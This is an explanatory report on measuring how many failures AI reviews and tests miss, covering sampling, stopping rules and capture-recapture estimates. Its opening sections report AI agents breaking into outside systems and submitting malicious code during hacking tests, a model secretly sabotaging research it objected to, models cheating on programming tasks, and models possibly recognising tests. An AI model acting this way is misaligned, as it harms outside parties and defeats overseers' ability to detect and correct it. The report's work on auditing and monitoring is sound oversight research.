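Finding the four known incidents is much weaker evidence that the search would catch incidents that are harder to find. All four took place in exercises from one partner, where a setup mistake had left Claude connected to the internet. Anthropic knew about them before it began the wider search, so it knew what signs such incidents leave in a transcript. If the designers had adjusted the search until it found all four, success would have been guaranteed and the 47 percent bound would be meaningless. Even without such adjustments, people who know certain cases are likely to design a search suited to those cases. Like the pair of reviewers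 with the same blind spot, the search could then keep finding the known incidents and miss other kinds.

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) give a similar warning about their experiments in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, which tested how AI agents behave in invented workplaces. In one scenario, an agent objected to the research it had to help with. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs, while ten other models never did in a total of 200 runs. But the researchers developed the scenario by testing it on a few models, especially Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. They caution that a low rate for a given model may mean only that they did not find the version of the scenario most likely to make that model misbehave.

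### What the tests before release had missed

Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had regularly described its surroundings as simulated. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed both poor security and misaligned behavior. By September it had concluded that Claude had disregarded considerable evidence that the systems were real. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said.

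Anthropic's staff had therefore found the right transcripts but at first misjudged what they contained. Similarly, some programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study produced evidence of a defect without realizing what it meant. Someone who counted alignment failures by Anthropic's July description might have counted none, even with all three incidents on the list. The wider search also depended on this kind of judgment, since it reported only incidents of "similar or worse severity".

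All four incidents happened during tests that Anthropic regularly runs before releasing a model, so the evidence was in the company's own files. But those tests measure how well a model can hack. In July, Anthropic acknowledged that it and Irregular could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

Anthropic relies on separate alignment audits to look for undesired behavior before release, but it wrote that these audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The company had seen milder forms of the same behavior and reported them when it released earlier models, but it underestimated how serious the behavior could become.

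The audits had never created the conditions that led to the incidents. Anthropic says it had not tried a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within the permitted scope. After the incidents, it built a simulated one, in which Claude Mythos 5, the model in the incident that worries Anthropic most, did something severely harmful in 82 percent of runs. Two later models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31 and 33 percent.

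Before release, Mythos 5 scored about the same on Anthropic's alignment tests as an earlier model, Mythos Preview. The tests didn't include the conditions under which the behavior was common, and nobody knows how often those conditions arise in ordinary use. Anthropic warns that the 82 percent figure is probably higher than a fixed test would produce, because the program running the exercise tries to provoke bad behavior.

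Anthropic now tests for these situations but thinks its tests probably have other gaps. It is adding tasks that run for thousands of steps, tasks that are impossible as stated, and settings with several agents. It still calls finding every failure before release an unsolved problem.

Anthropic also checked whether its monitors would have caught the three July incidents. A monitor that reads transcripts afterward would have flagged two and missed the one involving Mythos 5. Newer monitors, which can stop an action as it happens, caught the behavior reliably. By the same arithmetic as before, catching three incidents out of three shows only that recall is above about 37 percent, with 95 percent confidence (0.05^(1/3)). Anthropic also introduced these monitors after the incidents came to light.

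### METR's doubts about an earlier audit

METR had questioned Anthropic's alignment audits months earlier. In February 2026, Anthropic gave METR a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, METR agreed that this risk was very low but not negligible. It mainly disagreed with Anthropic about the alignment assessment's sensitivity, meaning the chance that the assessment would detect a problem if there was one. Sensitivity in this sense is closer to recall than to *d′*, which psychologists also call sensitivity.

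METR judged each of the report's main claims separately. It agreed that the assessment had found no evidence of dangerous, coherent misaligned goals, but marked its view as "uncertain" on the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment. Finding no such goals is reassuring only if the assessment would probably have detected them if they existed, so METR could accept the first claim and still doubt how much it proved.

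METR had two main reasons for doubt. The model might have recognized some tests and behaved differently in them, and the assessment had missed some less serious misbehavior. For example, while measuring the model's skill at programming tasks, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, though it did not check the two models in exactly the same way. On another set of programming tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10 percent of runs. METR took the missed behaviors as a sign that others might remain undetected, some of them perhaps more severe.

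METR also criticized the evidence that Opus 4.6 had limited abilities. Anthropic had asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools. Three first said it was likely and two said it was already possible, but all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up, and its report said that none of the 16 thought so. METR worried that the follow-up had put pressure on them. Rechecking only the alarming answers has the same weakness as checking only flagged transcripts, because it can't identify anyone who was wrong to say no.

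METR was also concerned that an automated scan of Anthropic's training environments had failed to run on 4 percent of them. The scan looked for incentives that might teach a model to seek power. In this case, Anthropic had people check that the unscanned environments didn't look more worrying than the rest, which substantially reduced METR's uncertainty.

Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions from METR and revised the report in March. METR then dropped two significant objections and six minor ones, but not its objection to the assessment's sensitivity. In a second review, METR (2026) reached the same overall conclusion about the risk.

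Anthropic has since acknowledged some of the same problems. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. It adds that some forms of misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than expected. METR had also recommended that Anthropic monitor close to 100 percent of its staff's use of Claude Code, its programming agent, instead of 10 percent. By September, Anthropic said its monitoring covered nearly all internal use of AI agents.

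When METR wrote its first review, neither METR nor Anthropic knew that an early version of the model under review had broken into an outside system in January. This doesn't confirm METR's criticism, because the incident went unnoticed for a different reason. Nobody had examined the transcript for signs of a break-in. The incident also involved a test version of Opus 4.6, not the one Anthropic released.

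METR wrote that it would have been less sure of its conclusion if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. Those weeks are less reassuring if the victims of an incident may not notice it, and neither of the two organizations that Anthropic reached in July had noticed theirs.

METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents, initially for eight weeks, with wide access to transcripts and staff. It does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026. Its other recent work on Anthropic addresses different questions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on that report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research.

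### How other organizations found their failures

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered an incident of its own on July 28, 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking challenge that it had run 122 times with seven models, deliberately giving them internet access. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving one of the test systems. Staff traced this to a run in which an agent had submitted malicious code to a public software project, and stopped the tests within an hour.

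AISI then reviewed all 122 runs using automated scanning and expert reading. It found 19 unauthorized actions in ten runs, the earliest from July 25. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the ten were among the 43 runs of Claude Mythos 5. The tenth involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts can study 122 runs far more closely than anyone could study 481 million transcripts, so this search may well have had higher recall than Anthropic's. But AISI started it only after an alarm from a system built for another purpose. AISI says monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran could have caught the behavior sooner.

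Anthropic's discoveries also began outside its routine reviews. It looked for the first three incidents because of OpenAI's disclosure, and it came across the fourth set of transcripts because METR needed material for an investigation. But these cases can't show what share of failures routine reviews catch. Companies have less reason to publish reports about problems that a routine review stopped early, so public incidents probably overrepresent the failures those reviews missed.

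Reviewers may still find more missed failures. AISI is auditing its past tests for similar behavior that it didn't notice at the time. METR has also searched its own tests. In *Update on Security at METR*, published in August, METR (2026) wrote that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking other organizations, and promised a more detailed account.

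## Sampling the material that reviewers did not flag

Anthropic, AISI and METR looked for missed failures by searching their records again. Another approach is to have people judge a random sample of the items that nobody flagged. Lawyers call this an elusion test, after elusion, the share of unflagged items that are failures. The test doesn't depend on anyone's idea of where failures are likely to be, and it gives an estimate of recall with a margin of error. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that judging only flagged items can never provide such a margin.

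### From six failures to a recall of 29 percent

In the running example, reviewers flagged 200 of 100,000 transcripts and confirmed 160 failures. An elusion test then has four steps:

1. Draw a random sample from the 99,800 unflagged transcripts, giving each the same chance of selection. Here the sample has 1,500.
2. Have people judge the sample without knowing which transcripts the reviewers flagged. Mixing in some flagged ones stops the judges from assuming that everything they see is fine. In this case they find 6 failures among the 1,500.
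3. Multiply up. Elusion is 6 / 1,500, or 0.4 percent, and 0.4 percent of 99,800 is about 399 missed failures.
4. Compute recall, which is 160 / (160 + 399), or about 29 percent.

The reviewers missed more than twice as many failures as they found, even though 99.6 percent of the transcripts they passed over were fine.

A different sample of 1,500 might have contained three failures or ten. The exact binomial 95 percent confidence interval for elusion is 0.15 to 0.87 percent, which means 147 to 867 missed failures and a recall of 16 to 52 percent. e-Discovery Team (2015) calls this method of converting an interval for missed documents into a range for recall "ei-Recall". The range is wide, but it is enough to refute a claim of 75 percent recall. A sample four times as large, with 24 failures, would narrow the range to between 21 and 38 percent.

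The single best estimate also tends to be too high on average. If the sample had contained three failures instead of six, estimated recall would have risen by 16 points, to 44 percent, whereas nine failures would have lowered it by only 8 points, to 21 percent. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) gives an example in which true recall is 25 percent but the average estimate is 31 percent, using samples of 100 documents from each side. The bias is worse when samples are small and relevant documents are rare. In the running example it is only about 3 points.

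### What a clean sample proves

If a sample of the unflagged material contains no failures, the estimated recall is 100 percent. Webber points out that this gives people who evaluate their own work a reason to keep samples small.

The remedy is to ask how many failures could remain. If a share *p* of the unflagged items are failures, the chance that *n* random items include none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest elusion that is still plausible:

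(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After a clean sample of 100, elusion could still be as high as about 3 percent, which would mean some 2,900 missed failures and a recall of 5 percent. After a clean sample of 1,500, it could be as high as 0.2 percent, or about 199 missed failures, so the company can claim with 95 percent confidence only that recall is at least 45 percent.

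Higher claims need much larger samples. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give a formula for the number of items to read, *N*(1 − 0.05^(1/*m*)), where *N* is the number of unflagged items and *m* is the smallest number of misses that the test has to rule out. For the running example, it gives:

| Recall to establish | Missed failures allowed | Clean sample needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 160 | 1,840 |
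| 80% | 40 | 7,030 |
| 90% | 17 | 15,300 |
| 95% | 8 | 28,300 |

Even a good review will often fail such a test. If reviewers had missed only 20 failures, for a recall of 89 percent, a sample of 7,030 would still have a 77 percent chance of containing at least one of them. If it did, the company couldn't use the sample to claim 80 percent recall.

Choosing transcripts more cleverly cannot avoid most of this work. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove a minimum sample size for any method that is valid wherever the failures might be, including methods that pick each item based on the previous ones. For the 80 percent claim, a method that passes a flawless review at least 95 percent of the time needs a minimum of about 2,200 transcripts on average.

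Reviewers learn much more from the same effort when they have already found thousands of items. In an example from Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, software selects 30,000 of 100,000 sentences for review. A sample of 500 selected sentences contains 100 relevant ones, and a sample of 300 unselected sentences contains none. These results imply that the software found at least 4,983 relevant sentences and missed at most 853, so its recall is at least 85 percent. One relevant sentence among the 300 would have lowered that minimum to 79 percent.

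### When the judges miss failures too

All these figures assume that judges recognize every failure in the sample. If they recognize only half, the six failures they found stand for about twelve, the estimated number of missed failures doubles to about 798, and estimated recall falls from 29 to 17 percent. In general, the corrected number of misses is the original estimate divided by the share of failures that the judges recognize. The same correction applies to clean samples. If judges recognize half of the failures, the lower bound on recall from a clean sample of 1,500 falls from 45 to 29 percent.

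Judges can also mistake good transcripts for failures. If they do this with one good transcript in 500, about three of the six failures in the sample will be false alarms, and true recall is about 44 percent. This error is easy to correct, because a second person can check six transcripts carefully. Finding the failures that judges overlooked is harder, because it means rechecking the other 1,494. Experts may also disagree about what counts as a failure, as the legal studies found.

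### Testing until the result is good

A team that finds failures in an elusion test will often improve its search and test again, and may stop the first time the result is good enough. This makes its final estimate of the share of failures caught too high, because testing can end on a sample that happens to contain unusually few of the failures the team missed.

A team might decide to stop searching only when a sample of 300 transcripts contains no failures. With 399 missed failures, a sample would pass this test about 30 percent of the time. If the team tries up to five times with new samples, it has an 83 percent chance of passing even if its changes to the search find none of the missed failures. Lewis and colleagues report that repeated tests like this are common in legal work.

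Using one sample throughout doesn't remove the bias. Many teams label a random sample before they start, check after each batch how much of it they have found, and stop when that share reaches the target. Lewis and colleagues show the problem with a collection in which every document is relevant and the target is 50 percent. If the sample has *n* documents and the collection is large, average recall at the stopping point is

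½ × *n* / (*n* + 1)

With a sample of ten, that is 45 percent. The shortfall shrinks as the sample grows. But Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021) note in *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* that even when the estimate is unbiased, a team that stops when it equals the target will miss the target about half the time.

The simplest solution is to test once. Bagdouri, Webber and colleagues (2013), in *Towards Minimizing the Annotation Cost of Certified Text Classification*, recommend that the team finish the search using any method and as many informal checks as it likes. The team then chooses a sample size, draws a fresh sample and accepts the result. If the search fails the test, the team can use the sample to improve the search, but needs another fresh sample to test it again.

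A team that wants several attempts can divide the 5 percent risk of error among them in advance. With five attempts at 1 percent each, the rule of three becomes a rule of 4.6, so each clean sample has to be about 50 percent larger.

### Rules for when to stop

Lewis and colleagues also devised a stopping rule that lets a team check its progress constantly and still guarantees a minimum recall. Before the search, somebody outside the team reads random items until they have found a set number of failures, say 14, and keeps these secret from the team. The team searches however it likes and stops when it has found all 14. If the team had found less than 80 percent of all failures at a given point, the chance that it had found all 14 would be less than 0.8¹⁴, or 4.4 percent.

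The rule also works with larger secret samples, of which the team may miss a few. What matters is that the number to find is settled in advance. For a recall of at least 80 percent with 95 percent confidence, Lewis and colleagues calculate these stopping points:

| Failures in the secret sample | Number the team must find | Estimated recall at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 100% |
| 22 | 21 | 95% |
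| 30 | 28 | 93% |
| 50 | 45 | 90% |
| 158 | 135 | 85% |
| 457 | 380 | 83% |

With a sample of only 14 failures, the team searches longer than it needs to because it has to find even the most obscure one. In one of their simulations, the longest of 100 reviews took 14 times as much work with a sample of 14 as with a sample of 30. But larger samples take more reading to collect. If the running example has 559 failures in 100,000 transcripts, the outsider will read about 180 transcripts for each failure found, or about 2,500 to find 14.

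In *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews*, Fletcher and Stevenson (2026) compared several stopping rules on 135 questions about the accuracy of medical tests. One rule stopped when the search had found five randomly chosen relevant studies. This rule guarantees a recall of only about 55 percent, but its average recall was 99.9 percent, and it saved just a third of the reading.

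They argue that in many cases reviewers should stop once they can answer their question, whatever share of the relevant studies they have found. Under one of their rules, the search stopped once the evidence placed a test's accuracy clearly above or below a chosen threshold. By then only 31 to 42 percent of the relevant studies had been found, but the verdict matched that of the full evidence in 93 to 97 percent of cases. Such a rule would suit an AI company that only has to decide whether a model is safe enough to release, if a few serious failures would settle the matter, but not one that has to find and repair each type of failure.

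Other rules rely on assumptions to avoid the work of random sampling. One kind fits a curve to the rate at which relevant documents turn up. *Stopping Methods for Technology Assisted Reviews based on Point Processes* (2023) describes such a rule and cautions that its confidence setting is not the share of reviews that will reach their target. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) instead estimates the total number of relevant documents from how often several searches find the same ones.

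### The 2,399-document sample

A sample size of 2,399 documents became famous among lawyers for reasons that had little to do with recall. Peck (2012), in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe et al*, approved the use of software to sort about three million electronic documents in a discrimination lawsuit against an advertising company, apparently the first such decision by a court. The parties agreed on a random sample of 2,399 documents to help train the software. The company proposed a second sample of the same size at the end, drawn from the documents that the software had rejected, to check that none was highly relevant.

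The sample size comes from a formula used in opinion polling. Estimating any percentage to within 2 points with 95 percent confidence takes at most 2,401 random items, or 2,399 after adjusting for a collection of three million.

A margin of error of 2 points is reasonable for a poll but far too wide for measuring elusion. OrcaTec's *Da Silva Moore Plaintiffs Slash and Burn their Way Through eDiscovery* (2012), a blog post from a company that sold competing software, reports that the first sample contained 36 relevant documents. That suggests about 45,000 relevant documents in the whole collection of three million, or 1.5 percent. A margin of 2 points is 60,000 documents, which is more than the estimated total of relevant ones.

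The plaintiffs wanted a final sample of 16,555 documents. OrcaTec objected that a sample of rejected documents can't reveal recall on its own, whatever its size. That is true, although the first sample had supplied a rough total of relevant documents for comparison. OrcaTec suggested checking whether the second sample had significantly fewer relevant documents than the first, which would mean 21 or fewer. But finding 21 would imply about 26,000 missed documents and a recall of around 40 percent.

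The sample did have some value, because if the second 2,399 had contained nothing relevant, the rule of three would have put an upper limit of about 3,750 on the misses, or 8 percent of the estimated total.

Yang and colleagues describe an "odd fixation" on the number in legal work. It even became the basis for a stopping rule that ends a review after 2,399 documents plus 1.2 for every relevant one found. In the running example, the rule would stop a team that had found 160 failures after 2,591 transcripts, even if there were ten million to review.

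### Sampling more where failures are likelier

Reviewers usually have some idea of which unflagged items are most suspicious. Suppose that an AI scanner scored 4,800 of the 99,800 unflagged transcripts just below the threshold for a flag, and gave the other 95,000 low scores. In stratified sampling, the company samples each group separately and adds up the results. It might read 500 transcripts from the suspicious group and find 32 failures, then read 1,000 from the other group and find one. The estimated number of missed failures is

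4,800 × 32/500 + 95,000 × 1/1,000 = 307 + 95 = 402

This result is almost the same as the previous one and comes from the same 1,500 transcripts, but it is more precise. A simple random sample would need about 3,400 transcripts to match that precision. The gain comes from reading more transcripts in the group that contains most of the missed failures.

Stratified sampling means the company reads fewer of the transcripts that seemed safe. The one failure found in the low-scoring group counts as 95, so a single mistake by a judge changes the total by almost a quarter. The method can also give a weaker guarantee. If neither sample had contained a failure, there could still be about 285 failures in the low-scoring group alone, compared with 199 in the whole set if a simple random sample of 1,500 had contained none. Stratified sampling is therefore better for estimating how many failures reviewers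 missed than for proving that they missed almost none.

### Failures that sampling can't reach

Random samples are of little use for very rare failures. If four of the missed failures in the running example are serious, a random sample of 1,500 has only a 6 percent chance of including any of them. Anthropic's wider search excluded about 472 million transcripts at its first stage. To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than five of these contained an incident, the company would have to judge a random sample of more than 200 million and find no incidents.

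An elusion test also covers only the material it samples, so an elusion test of Anthropic's July search would not have revealed the January incident. A red team can sample its own conversations to estimate how many harmful answers it overlooked, but the sample can't include answers to prompts that nobody sent. If an agent did something harmful that its transcript didn't record, even a perfect judge would mark the transcript as fine.

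## Estimating missed failures from overlaps and repeats

Random sampling takes a lot of reading because most of what people read contains no failures. Another approach takes far less because it estimates the number of missed failures using only those that reviewers have already found. The more often two reviewers find the same failures, the fewer others there probably are. Ecologists use this reasoning to count animals and species. But the estimates depend on assumptions about how people search, which reviews of AI systems often violate.

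### Two reviewers and thirty shared failures

Suppose reviewer A finds 60 failures in a set of transcripts. Reviewer B, working separately, finds 50, and 30 of those are also on A's list. B has therefore found half of A's failures. If B also finds half of the failures that A missed, B's 50 failures are half of the total, which must be 100. With *n*₁ and *n*₂ for the two reviewers' finds and *m* for the finds they share:

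*m* / *n*₁ ≈ *n*₂ / *N*

*N* ≈ *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m* = 60 × 50 / 30 = 100

Together the reviewers have found 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 different failures out of an estimated 100, so their estimated joint recall is 80 percent. Multiplying the 30 failures only A found by the 20 only B found, then dividing by the 30 both found, gives a direct estimate of 20 failures that both missed.

This method is called capture-recapture because ecologists use it to estimate animal populations. They might mark 60 fish in a lake, release them, later catch 50 fish, and find that 30 are marked. Statisticians call the version with two lists the Lincoln–Petersen estimate.

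The result is uncertain because the counts are small. With a standard correction for small counts, the estimated total is 99, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 84 to 115. Joint recall could therefore be from 70 to 95 percent. That range accounts only for random variation, and the method can also be wrong for other reasons.

### When both reviewers miss the same failures

If there are another 100 failures that neither reviewer can recognize, A still finds 60 and B finds 50, with 30 in common. The estimated total remains 100 and the estimated recall 80 percent, but there are now 200 failures and true recall is 40 percent. The two lists have not changed, so no calculation on them could reveal the difference.

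Reviewers can overestimate their recall even when they have some chance of catching every failure. For example, two independent reviewers might each have an 80 percent chance of catching each of 100 easy failures and a 10 percent chance of catching each of 100 hard ones. On average, each reviewer finds 90 failures, and both find 65 of the same ones, 64 of them easy. The estimated total is 90 × 90 / 65, or about 125. Together they have found 115 different failures, so they would estimate their recall at 92 percent, but it is actually 58 percent.

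The general rule follows from the expected overlap. If *a* and *b* are each failure's chances of being caught by A and by B, with averages *ā* and *b̄*, the estimated total is roughly

*N* / (1 + cov(*a*, *b*) / (*ā* × *b̄*))

The covariance, cov(*a*, *b*), is positive if the failures that A tends to catch are also the ones B tends to catch. The estimated total is then too low and the estimated recall too high. If the reviewers have different strengths, the covariance can be negative, in which case both errors reverse.

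The covariance is zero if one reviewer is equally likely to catch every failure, even if the other is much more likely to catch some failures than others. B meets this condition if B reviews a random sample and recognizes every failure in it. A's blind spots then don't distort the estimate, and the share of failures on B's list that A also caught, 30 / 50 or 60 percent, directly measures A's recall.

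Two copies of the same AI model, or two people with the same checklist, are much more likely to catch and miss the same failures. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (Tal, Kloos and colleagues, 2026) tested how consistently AI models find security flaws when they scan the same small JavaScript applications five times. It compared their findings with those of a conventional scanner sold by Snyk, the company behind the benchmark. According to ThreatCluster's *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0 Reveals Inconsistencies in LLM Security Findings*, 134 of the 158 findings that matched the scanner's appeared in all five scans. But even the best model configuration found 81 percent of the flaws the scanner reported. Someone who compared two scans by the same model could see a large overlap and wrongly conclude that the model had missed almost none of these flaws.

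The models also reported 161 findings that the scanner hadn't. Of these, 80 appeared in only one of the five scans and 22 in all five. Some may be real flaws and others false alarms. A false alarm that appears once looks like a rare failure in these calculations and makes the estimated total too high, so reviewers have to confirm each finding before counting it.

### Failures seen once and failures seen twice

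The same reasoning works for repeated test runs. Suppose a developer runs an AI agent 1,000 times and sees 30 types of failure, 12 of them in exactly one run and 4 in exactly two. The types seen only once or twice provide most of the information about the types the developer hasn't seen.

In 1984, the statistician Anne Chao published a formula for the smallest number of unseen types that fits such data. With *f*₁ for the number of types seen once, *f*₂ for the number seen twice and *n* for the number of runs, it is

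unseen types ≥ ((*n* − 1) / *n*) × *f*₁² / (2 × *f*₂) ≈ 12² / (2 × 4) = 18

The formula holds exactly, in expectation, if all failure types are equally rare and each appears λ times on average in the whole test. The expected numbers of types seen zero times, once and twice are then in the proportion 1 : λ : λ²/2. Squaring the second number and dividing by twice the third gives the first, whatever λ is. If some types are rarer than others, the expected number of unseen types is higher than this calculation gives, so the formula gives a lower bound.

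The agent therefore has at least about 48 failure types, and the test has revealed at most about 63 percent of them. These figures are rough because they depend heavily on the number of types that appeared exactly twice, which was 4. If it had been 8, the lower bound on unseen types would be 9, and if it had been 2, the bound would be 36. A version of the formula that corrects for small counts gives a bound of 13 for the actual data.

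There is no matching upper bound, because the agent could have another 1,000 failure types that each occur once in ten million runs, and the developer's 1,000 runs would have only about a 10 percent chance of including any of them.

A different question is how likely the next run is to reveal a new type. This probability is called the missing mass, and the Good–Turing estimate of it is

*f*₁ / *n* = 12 / 1,000 = 1.2 percent

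Alan Turing and I. J. Good invented this kind of estimate during the Second World War while working on the German navy's Enigma cipher, as The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* explains. One way to understand the formula is to compare each of the 1,000 runs with the other 999. If the 12 types seen once each came from a different run, then 12 of the runs showed something that no other run did.

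Based on the two results, the developer may have missed more than a third of the failure types, but only about one run in 80 would show any of the missing ones. If a million user sessions resembled the test runs, about 12,000 of them would still involve a failure type that the developer had never seen.

The formula needs a correction if several new types can appear in one run. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give the example of a program that enters a long, unexplored section of code on its hundredth run. The number of pieces of code seen only once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and the Good–Turing estimate rises to 10.21, although a probability cannot exceed 1. They recommend instead counting the runs that contain something seen only once. If all 12 of the developer's rare types had come from a single run, this would reduce the estimate from 1.2 to 0.1 percent.

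The results also depend on how people sort failures into types. Splitting one broad type into several narrow ones usually creates more types seen only once, which raises both estimates. *Measuring Brand and Source Discovery under Repeated LLM Queries* (2026) examines a similar problem with the brands and websites that language models mention when asked the same questions repeatedly. It applies estimators of this kind and tests how processing the data changes how complete the list appears.

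### Testers who follow their leads

Both formulas assume that each run is an independent draw from the same set of situations, and that each failure type keeps the same chance of appearing. A program that picks prompts at random from a fixed list comes close to meeting these assumptions. But most red teams try variations of prompts that produced something suspicious and abandon those that didn't.

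Suppose the developer in the example reproduces each of the 12 failures seen once. This is a good way to confirm them, but it leaves no types seen only once, so both formulas give zero even though the agent still has all its undiscovered failures. To use the formulas, the developer would have to leave the repeats out of the count.

Testers also learn as they go. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) describes this effect in automated testing and calls it adaptive bias. The testing program uses its earlier discoveries to choose new inputs, so its chance of finding a given error rises over time. Its earlier results therefore make the remaining risk look smaller than it is. Similarly, when a red team has just discovered a new style of attack, its earlier results can understate the remaining risk.

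Even a correct estimate applies only to the next run of the same test. Ordinary use can produce different failures, because red teams send prompts that users rarely would and don't think of everything users do.

### What fuzz testing has shown

Researchers have tried these formulas most thoroughly in fuzz testing, in which a program called a fuzzer runs software on many automatically generated inputs. In *STADS* (short for "Software Testing as Discovery of Species"), Böhme (2018) proposed treating each input as an animal caught by an ecologist, and the path that input takes through the code as the animal's species.

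In one test, a fuzzer had found 4,944 paths through an image library after 12 hours. It had taken 447 of them exactly once and 70 exactly twice. Chao's formula gives an estimate of about 1,427 paths that remained undiscovered, which would mean the fuzzer had found 78 percent. After 24 hours, 95 paths had appeared exactly once and 42 exactly twice, and the estimated share had risen to 98 percent.

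The fuzzer's display was misleading about its progress. After 12 hours, it showed that 18 minutes had passed since the last new path. After 24 hours, it showed 31 seconds, which suggested that discoveries were speeding up, but the chance that the next input would reveal a new path had fallen by almost 90 percent.

Chao's formula underestimated the total after 24 hours. The fuzzer had found about 5,100 paths by then, and the formula put the total at about 5,200, but by the end of a week the fuzzer had found 5,392. It had therefore found at most 95 percent of the paths after 24 hours. The formula's estimate after 12 hours, about 6,370, was too high if its final estimate of 5,408 was right.

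Böhme also ran ten 100-hour tests on each of six programs. The estimated total number of paths came within 10 percent of its final value in the first 12 hours for four programs, and in 48 hours for the other two. The final value was also an estimate, because nobody knew the true totals. On OpenSSL, the fuzzer had found an average of 1,041 paths after six hours. This was an estimated 86 percent of the total, which implied about 1,200 paths, but the fuzzer had found 1,356 by 48 hours.

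Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023), in *Reachable Coverage*, compared seven estimators. On five small programs whose true totals they could establish, all but one came within about 15 percent on average after an initial period. The estimators did worse on larger, real programs. The table shows how many basic blocks (short stretches of code) the fuzzer had reached, along with the total that one of Chao's formulas predicted after a day:

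| Program | Reached after one day | Estimated total after one day | Reached after one week |
|---|---|---|---|
| ffmpeg | 15,296 | 17,237 | 22,555 |
| freetype2 | 6,294 | 6,836 | 7,204 |
| gif2png | 486 | 486 | 506 |
| jasper | 3,959 | 4,517 | 4,584 |
| jsoncpp | 1,113 | 1,113 | 1,124 |
| readelf | 2,716 | 3,105 | 3,056 |

On five of the six programs, the fuzzer eventually reached more code than the total the formula had predicted. By the formula's estimate, the fuzzer had already reached everything in gif2png and jsoncpp after a day. Chao intended the formula as a lower bound, so these results do not contradict it. But a tester who treated the bound as the total would have overestimated how complete the test was.

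The researchers also examined week-long tests of 32 programs with 11 fuzzers. The discovery of new code appeared to level off on an ordinary time axis. On a logarithmic axis, where each step covers ten times as much time as the one before, it did so for only one program. The fuzzers kept reaching new code in the others, but each further gain took much longer than the last.

Fuzzers that learn from their discoveries are even harder to assess. Lee and Böhme tested two existing formulas designed for them on eight programs. One underestimated the chance of finding new code by a factor of at least 100 on every program, while the other typically overestimated it by a factor of 10 to 100. Results were better for a fuzzer that didn't learn. On the database program SQLite, a tester who wanted to stop once the chance of discovering new code fell below one in 1,000 should have stopped after about six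 minutes. Using Lee and Böhme's corrected formula, the tester would have stopped after seven minutes, compared with almost six hours using the ordinary Good–Turing estimate.

In *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025) propose testing such estimators on large artificial programs with a known total. For real programs, they suggest grouping the same data into 15-minute and then 60-minute periods, since a reliable estimate should barely change. An AI developer could run the same check by grouping its test runs into batches of different sizes.

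In *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) plan to examine a proposed rule that estimates become trustworthy when the items seen once no longer outnumber those seen twice. Under this rule, the developer with 12 types seen once and 4 seen twice would have to continue testing.

### Inspections and document review

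Software inspectors have used capture-recapture for decades. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, cites a 1992 study and a 2004 review of ten years of research as evidence that the method breaks down when inspectors' findings depend on one another. Inspectors who share a checklist, like the Bosch developers, are likely to have this problem.

In document review, estimates based on overlap can put the number of missed documents too low or too high. Searches built around the same word would find many of the same documents and miss the same ones, so a stopping rule that relied on their overlap, such as the 2024 rule based on Chao's estimator, could end the review too early. Disagreement about relevance also reduces overlap, and the formulas treat that as a sign of undiscovered documents. Such disagreement is a harder explanation to apply to the small overlap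 between Saracevic and Kantor's library searches, because they were searches rather than judgments of relevance.

AI reviewers do not necessarily make capture-recapture more useful. Theodoro describes a 2026 project by Parit Kansal that used several language models to look for wrong labels in a dataset. The capture-recapture confidence intervals were valid but so wide that they were no better than counting the errors found.

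### Counting actions that no log recorded

A harmful action missing from an agent's transcript may still have left traces in other records. Theodoro tested whether the overlap between several incomplete records could be used to estimate how many actions were missing from all of them.

The main experiment replayed recorded sessions in which AI agents handled support tickets. Each run had 316 to 353 actions, all recorded in a separate ledger so that Theodoro could check the estimates. The estimates used three other records. Two were logs of the agents' requests, one kept by the programs that sent them and one by the servers that received them. The third was the final state of the system, including any messages sent, which shows an action's effect unless a later action undid or overwrote it. During each run, Theodoro shut down the components that delivered the two logs for 15 to 45 seconds,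 so both logs lost records at the same time.

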